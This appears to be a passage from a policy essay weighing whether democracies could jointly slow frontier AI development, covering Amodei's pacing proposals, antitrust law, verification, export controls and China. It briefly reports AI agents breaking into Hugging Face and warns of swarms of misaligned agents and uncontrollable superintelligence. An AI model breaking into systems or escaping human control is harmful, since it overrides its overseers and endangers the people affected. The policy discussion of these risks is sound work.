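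The Soviet case is strong evidence that democracies can't rely on a rival's scientists, or its signature on a treaty, to know whether it is slowing down. It is weaker evidence that democracies are wrong to slow down among themselves. Moscow had decided on its program three years before Berg's letter, so the pause didn't cause it, and seven months without two types of experiment gave Soviet biology little chance to catch up. The democracies could take the risk of pausing because they were well ahead and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A longer pause with a rival as close behind as China is in AI would be far riskier.

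Weapons work was also easy to hide. *Nuclear blindness* describes how Biopreparat disguised it as ordinary drug and biotechnology production. If Katzke and Futerman are right that other countries could see a superintelligence project's data centers, inspectors would know where to look but would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

### Why biologists could stop more easily than AI companies

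The AI pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have lasted about as long as the biologists' deferral but been much broader, since Berg asked for a halt to only two types of experiment. A similarly narrow request in AI would be something like a ban on letting models train their successors without supervision.

The pause was easier to arrange because few biologists had to agree to it, and this is the part of the case that applies best to AI. Berg personally chose most of the people at Asilomar, and few other laboratories mattered. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so gathering the right people should be even easier. But biologists published their methods, while AI companies keep many of theirs secret and can use a stronger model for months before outsiders hear of it. A company could therefore break a pause secretly and still benefit from doing so.

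Public money made the biggest difference. The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most American research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing a career's worth of grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission. The NIH penalized his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years. The US government lacks this leverage over AI companies, which don't depend on public money the way the supersonic airliner did.

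Even in biology this power did not last. In 1986 American industry spent $6.2 billion on health research and the federal government spent $6.8 billion. By 1995 industry spent $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. The researchers Berg asked to wait in 1974 risked losing time and perhaps a discovery to a competitor. Few had investors, and none had promised a product.

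## Proposals for democracies to slow down together

Unlike biologists, AI companies have no public funder that can make them slow down. Some people who want a slower pace hope that democracies could agree on one because they share political values. But politicians and companies have mostly used those values to argue that democracies should beat China to powerful AI. Dario Amodei has used them to argue both for slowing down and for beating China, so his writings are a good test of whether they can support a slowdown.

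### From winning together to slowing together

In October 2024, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of AI chips, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its opponents would eventually find they were better off accepting the same bargain. The proposal did not include a slowdown, and three months later, in a Wall Street Journal op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming administration to seek "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

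In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei mostly rejected a slowdown. He argued that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he saw no way to make them stop. He thought only a modest version was realistic, in which democracies hold autocracies back by denying them chips, then use some of the time gained to build AI more carefully.

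In its May policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimated that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It wanted tighter export controls that could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It wanted a bigger lead partly for safety, arguing that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* the company's warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

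Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement anyway. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an attack he thought a stronger swarm could have turned into a catastrophe. Neither reason concerned China, so Amodei was asking democracies to slow down with a much smaller lead than Anthropic had called for in May.

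Amodei's position changed less than it seems, because he had already accepted in January that democracies could use part of a lead to be more cautious. He now saw this as more urgent and wanted companies to agree on a limit, but he still opposed stopping. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers can now learn a lot from current models. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

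Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are consistent if he doubts that anyone will meet the condition soon.

### How the three steps would work

The September plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts (for example from the testing group METR) who would have much the same access as employees. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second step, "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In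 the third, the United States and other democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Coordination among democracies is the step that would slow development, and it requires companies to decide what to limit. Leicht and Singer (2026) list three candidates in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*: models' capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between serving customers and building new systems. A cap on computing power is the easiest to check because evaluators can use a data center's records, but companies could still progress by finding better training methods. A limit on capabilities targets the danger directly, but a company may not know how capable a model is until it has trained it. Rules about dividing resources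 would give companies a reason to label research as customer service.

Once the companies had chosen a limit, evaluators would monitor compliance and the government would write the limit into law so that no company could drop out. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused, the risk would be almost as great as before. Singer adds that the science of verification is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

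In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, who can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbors at Anthropic earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators whom the AI industry pays well will depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

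This objection is strong against the voluntary version but weaker against the whole plan, because Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Nearly all frontier developers in democracies are American, so "democratic coordination" would mostly be an agreement among companies in one country and would have little to do with shared values between nations. Other democracies contribute mainly through the chip supply chain. Britain has some influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Europe has a few companies further behind, such as Mistral.

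### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agree to hold back better models, their customers get worse products than competition would give them, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. Good intentions are not much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. Unlike Amodei, the carmakers wanted to slow a safety technology, but they too were competitors jointly holding back a product.

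Antitrust concerns came up before the September call. In June the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI that designs its own successor and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit may fail, because executives can praise each other's essays without agreeing to anything. But plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses, and that threat alone could lead company lawyers to stop executives from discussing a limit.

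AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements on prices or on which customers to serve.

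A narrower permission would be easier to defend. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from a cartel. The antitrust agencies had asked in February for public comments on new guidance for collaboration among competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued in its comment that such collaboration can increase competition, especially in AI.

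AI companies probably need an antitrust exemption to agree on how fast to improve their products, but probably not to share test methods and incident reports. They have found it easy to cooperate against Chinese competitors. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). That did not require them to compete less with each other.

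If Congress set the limit, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The main obstacle is therefore political. When David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, the Justice Department could easily have backed him up with a letter saying that it did not intend to sue. The letter would not have stopped private lawsuits, but it would have shown that he was serious.

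### Why democracies might slow together

Amodei's case for slowing with other democracies, before China agrees to anything, depends on four premises:

1. Democracies are ahead of China in frontier AI.
2. The lead is large enough to leave time for a slowdown.
3. Democracies trust each other enough to check that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace and keeping chips from China.
4. China can join later.

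The evidence for a lead is good, particularly in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic has lobbied for those controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but Chinese executives also complain about a chip shortage. The lead in models is much smaller, at two or three months by Graylin's estimate and somewhat more by Anthropic's.

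### How much time a lead buys

If democracies halve the speed at which their models improve while China continues at full speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so a three-month lead lasts six months. During those six months they make the progress they would otherwise have made in three, which leaves three extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more gradually but yield the same three extra months.

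More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, and let *s* and *r* be the speeds of the democracies and of China as fractions of normal. The democracies gain (1 − *s*)*L* / (*r* − *s*) extra months before China catches up, as long as China is faster. If China stays at full speed, *r* is 1 and the extra time equals the lead. The table shows the extra time when democracies go at half speed.

| Lead at the start | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
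| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | No limit |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | No limit |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | No limit |

If China doesn't slow at all, democracies would need a lead of about 12 to 24 months to gain Amodei's "extra year or two", the same lead Anthropic wanted to have by 2028. With the lead that Graylin estimates, they could gain only two or three months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead, but that would be true only if something slowed China as well.

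Chip controls might do that. Copying might matter too, and Anthropic's account of it supports slowing down more than the company acknowledges. If Chinese companies stay close partly by training on the answers of American models, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, and they would slow down too. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The calculation also assumes steady progress. If AI speeds up its own development, giving up a lead would matter more than the table suggests.

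Defenders of safety rules often say the United States is far enough ahead to adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that current safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Both are probably right about testing and disclosure, but a slowdown of a year or two would reduce the American lead far more than those measures would. Astral Codex Ten also notes that most people who want a pause want one that China joins, so its estimate was not meant to defend a pause by democracies alone.

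### Do democracies trust each other enough?

Export controls on chipmaking machines are the best evidence of what allied democracies will do together about AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American exports without waiting for its allies. The controls would have been much less effective without the Netherlands, home of the machine maker ASML, and Japan, whose companies make other essential equipment. Both governments agreed in January 2023 to follow. Japan's rules, which took effect that July, covered 23 kinds of equipment and did not name China. The Dutch rules took effect in September, but ASML could keep shipping under existing licenses until the end of the year.

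Nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024 went to China. When Washington asked for limits on servicing machines that Chinese chipmakers already owned, the Dutch prime minister said he would take ASML's interests into account. Peter Wennink, who had just retired as head of ASML, complained that ideology rather than facts was driving the debate. Allies also had to worry about retaliation, since China had announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, days after the Dutch published their export rules.

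The allies did eventually act, at some cost to their own companies, and ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines. But the bargaining took years, and the disputes were about money, not political values. It is also much easier to ask an ally to keep a machine from a rival than to slow down its own companies.

The United States has not been a steady partner either. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told senators in December that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That same month, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to China when Nvidia is allowed to sell there. The United States tightened its limits again in November 2026.

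Checking compliance would need something like the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together to see whether their methods give the same results, as they would need to for any shared limit on capabilities. The network has no power to enter a company or demand access to a model. Technical ability and willingness to help seem to have mattered more for membership than shared values, since Freedom House rates Kenya and Singapore "partly free".

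In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. In September 2026 the White House temporarily kept new American models from Britain's institute. Under a joint slowdown, other democracies would mainly need to check American companies, because those companies lead the field, and Washington has shown that it can block that access even for its closest ally.

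Shared values have produced one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Britain, the European Union and the United States were among the first to sign it in September 2024. It commits its members to keep AI consistent with those three principles and to consider moratoriums or bans on some uses. It does not address how fast companies may improve their models, exempts national security, and lets each country choose how to apply the rules to private companies. The drafters included the United States, Japan and Canada as well as Europeans, so democracies can agree on a text about values, but this one did not require any of them to give up a competitive advantage.

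Democracies also have different interests, as France showed when it refused a nuclear test ban that would have left it behind. A European government that hopes to build its own AI industry could object for the same reason to a limit that preserved the American lead.

### Whether China would join later

Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. That is plausible if weakness makes Beijing more willing to deal. But Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. It could also respond by spending more, stealing more or, at worst, attacking data centers before the lead became permanent. Leicht and Singer think Beijing rejected the September call partly because it fiercely opposes American containment, but that its position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic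 risks in their own models.

Amodei has described two arrangements, and China could join only one of them without changing how it governs. In June he proposed a coalition whose members would share chips, defend each other, keep chipmaking tools from adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. It would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit others that met its standards. The Chinese Communist Party could hardly meet them while it used AI for surveillance in Xinjiang. The third step of his September plan would only require China to limit the pace of its AI development and let others check. A slowdown needs the second kind of agreement, because making it depend on coalition membership would give Beijing a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with AI safety.

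Washington could instead offer a joint limit first and present chip controls as the penalty for refusing it. The offer would then include relief from the controls, which China wants, while in Amodei's November version the United States seeks coordination and keeps the controls regardless. But nobody can take back chips once they are in China, so any relief would have to come in small installments, or as access to computers outside China that their owners could switch off if Beijing cheated.

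Whatever the offer, verifying China's compliance remains a technical problem. *Akash's shortform* quotes a passage, apparently from the Anthropic Institute's June essay, warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Their inputs have many other uses, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Data centers are hard to hide, but, as with the Soviet biological weapons program, it would be difficult to find out what goes on inside them.

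### Critics of the alliance strategy

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the "entente" within weeks of Amodei's 2024 essay, calling it a suicide race. He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, everybody loses when anyone builds one. He thought the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to ban uncontrollable AI once they understood this, and could still compete in building AI tools that people control. Amodei conceded part of this in September when he warned about a swarm of misaligned agents. He still thinks careful companies can make AI safe, and he said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

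Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. This is a good objection to Amodei, who assumes they would when he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines.

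Another criticism is that describing AI as a race between democracies and autocracies weakens people in China who want safety rules. Anthropic reports that more researchers in Chinese AI companies and policy circles worry about safety than before, and that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. If those researchers need political support at home, it can't help them that the main American advocate of slowing calls a possible Chinese lead one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. The only direct evidence for this effect is the complaint about the AI Action Plan by the Chinese participant at the Shanghai meeting. The effects of the language are also hard to separate from those of the policy, because chip controls would hold China back however American officials described them.

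Critics on the other side think that any slowdown helps China, or that Anthropic uses China to get the rules it wants. An opinion article in The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, accuses the company of "manipulating genuine geopolitical risks" to justify regulations that would cement its dominance. It also objects to adopting strict rules at home before negotiating with China. That objection is fair if the rules slow American companies a lot, because their lead would shrink during the talks. A short slowdown with a fixed end date would limit the damage, because democracies could return to full speed if China had not joined by then. They would have lost a few months but learned something about whether Beijing would cooperate.

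### Appealing to a common danger

Proposals can also ask countries to slow down because they face the same danger, rather than because they share values. Some researchers who signed the July statement on pacing made that appeal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as in the Manhattan Project.

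Basing an agreement on a shared danger gives rivals and allies the same reason to slow down, so no country has to pass a test of values to join. It also avoids telling Beijing that the agreement's purpose is to keep China behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while each considered the other's system of government a menace.

This appeal works only on people who believe in the danger. Beijing called the September warnings fear-mongering and Trump called them a hoax, so neither of the two leaders whose agreement matters most was convinced. Zhang and Dafoe's article about a danger to all of humanity did not measurably change Americans' support for cooperating with China, although that was in 2018, when the danger was much more abstract. Serious incidents could persuade people faster than warnings have, particularly if they happened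 in both Chinese and American laboratories.

Common danger fits Amodei's reasoning better than shared values do. Both reasons he gave in September for slowing were dangers, and he cited shared values to explain whom to slow with first and whom to stay ahead of. Democracies would share those dangers with China even if they never agreed with it about elections or censorship. Just after the September call, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments discuss pacing directly at that month's summit, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns and some joint use of AI research. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, hoped this would create room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but not to discuss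 pace.
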